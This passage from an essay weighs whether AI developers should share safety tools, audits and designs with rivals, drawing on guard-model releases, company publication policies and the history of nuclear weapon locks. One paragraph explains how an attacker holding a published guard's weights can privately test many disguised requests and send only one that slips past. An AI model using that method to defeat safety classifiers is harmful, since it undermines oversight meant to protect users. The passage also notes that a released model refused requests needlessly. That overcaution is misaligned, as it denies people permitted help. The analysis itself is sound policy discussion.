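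Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the chat company Discord, the safety firm SafetyKit and ROOST, a non-profit that supplies open safety software, worked with OpenAI on the models. ROOST started a community for users of such models at the same time, and its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* announced a joint hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face for December 2025. This shows interest from organisations that already cared about online safety, but it is weak evidence of wider uptake because a company that helps test a tool before launch may never use it in its own product.

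OpenAI later published a set of ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, which developers can translate or adapt. OpenAI noted that the rules do not reflect all of its internal policies or safeguards. A company that shares a safety tool may still withhold the part that took the most experience to write.

Auditing tools have spread in a similar way. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model simulates users and software tools in an invented situation, and another scores the tested model's conduct in the resulting conversations. A researcher can describe a situation in a few sentences and have it tested within minutes. The British government's AI Security Institute was among the first outside users. Releasing such tools is an example of publishing tests but not the design.

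The best evidence that outsiders benefit from released safety work comes from a much smaller project. Because Maini's team released SafeLM, Minder's team could discover that it refused requests needlessly, and Shang's team could use it as a teacher for other models. Neither team could have done this from a description of the results alone. Hibbard had expected openness to work this way, though SafeLM was far too weak for its release to be dangerous.

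Publishing a guard's weights also helps attackers. Suppose an attacker's method of disguising a dangerous request gets past a guard 1% of the time. On a company's own service, a few dozen failures might get the attacker's account closed. With a copy of the guard, the attacker can try 300 variations in private, with about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one passes, and then send only the one that worked. The main model may still refuse it, and a company can retrain its own copy of the guard or change the rules, but a small company that uses the published version unchanged has less protection than it would expect from the guard's test scores.

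### What the companies share

The leading AI companies have long treated safety research differently from capability research. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. By 2023 Anthropic said it rarely published capability research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. That year Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. Both statements appear in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how AI companies and people in other dangerous fields handle information.

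Google DeepMind did become more restrictive about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had begun to delay generative AI papers it considered strategically important by six months. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to protect Google's lead over competitors. A company has that reason to withhold capability results whether or not it worries about AGI, so a restrictive policy alone is poor evidence of caution.

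Whether a company publishes its safety research is a better test of its intentions, because withholding it is harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal, including the accounts of their own failures in 2026. Anthropic described its two-stage guard, including the weight it gave each score, in enough detail for a competitor to build something similar, but did not release the guard itself. In January 2026 it also published the constitution it uses to train Claude and gave up its copyright in the text, so rivals can train on it. This is close to what Krakovna proposed in 2016.

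Each company makes these choices for itself, and Wasil and colleagues pointed out a weakness in that arrangement. If several groups hold the same dangerous result, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it. Suppose ten companies have made the same discovery and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Secrecy therefore needs agreement among everyone likely to make the discovery, whereas one company can publish a safety method without asking the others.

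Wasil and colleagues wanted each company to set up a board, with members from its safety and security teams, to review findings that could contribute to a catastrophe. They also proposed that companies store sensitive findings in private, dated archives, so that researchers could later prove they had made a discovery first and would have one less reason to rush to publish. They looked to biology, computer security and nuclear technology as models, because people in those fields have argued for decades about what to publish.

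The companies have also made some joint arrangements, mainly to share warnings. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results. Neither arrangement obliges a company that finds a working safety method to give it to its rivals. The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 concern when to build, not what to share.

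### What researchers think about publishing

Surveys give only a rough idea of what people in the field would prefer. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those they invited. Roughly six in ten agreed that research institutions should review machine-learning work for possible harms before publication. Those who answered may have cared more about such questions than those who didn't.

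In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and non-profit organisations about 50 possible safety practices. Of the 51 who answered, 98% agreed that AGI companies should have outsiders audit their models. The sample was small and hand-picked, so the survey shows agreement within a fairly close community rather than across the profession.

Both surveys are now mostly of historical interest because they predate the accidents and training pauses of 2026. Neither included a question about whether a group with a working safety design should give it to careless competitors, and answers to the related questions may not show what respondents thought about that. Someone who wants potentially harmful papers reviewed may still think safety methods should always be shared freely, and someone who supports outside audits may want the audited company to keep its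 methods secret.

### Sharing nuclear locks with rivals

Governments have faced a version of that question with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials then described the idea in public, partly because they wanted the Soviet Union to hear about it, since a Soviet weapon fired by a rebellious officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders from Moscow.

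The United States shared the principle but kept the circuits secret. Soviet engineers developed their own controls. It is hard to say how much the American disclosure influenced them, since the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to keep its weapons under tight control.

Later American governments were less willing to share. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share the locks with China. After 2001 the Bush administration spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, including on fences, detectors and training, but did not hand over the locks. Some American officials feared that recipients would learn too much about the design of American weapons from the technology. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable Pakistan's weapons.

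In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes such differences partly to the technology. A rival can copy a simple safety device once it knows the idea. Copying a more complex one takes hands-on help from the engineers who built it, and they can hardly help without revealing other secrets. Early locks were fairly separate from the rest of the weapon, while later ones were deep inside it.

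The same distinction fits the AI cases fairly well. A guard model is a separate component, and companies give guards away. RLHF was a simple idea that other developers could copy from a paper. MIRI was working on safety that would be part of the AI's foundation, and it kept its work secret for much the same reason that American officials withheld the later locks from China. The history also shows that a government can want its enemy to be safer and act on it, even during an arms race. AGI developers have a similar motive, because a disaster at a competitor could kill them too.

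But the comparison with nuclear locks fails in two ways that matter for AGI. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, and a lock didn't help it build more bombs or make them more powerful, whereas RLHF improved the products of the developers who used it and drew in new competitors. American officials could also decide case by case whom to help, because only a handful of states had nuclear weapons, but anyone can read a published paper on AI.

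Engineers could also test a lock by trying to open it, and they understood the weapon it was attached to. The lock only had to stop unauthorised people, since the weapon had no aims of its own. Pakistan's suspicion applies more directly to AI. A company or government that receives a safety design from a rival has to trust that the design contains no hidden control, and if it involves a trained network, the recipient would have no reliable way to check. A full explanation of how the design works would reassure the recipient more than a finished component would, but it would also reveal the most.
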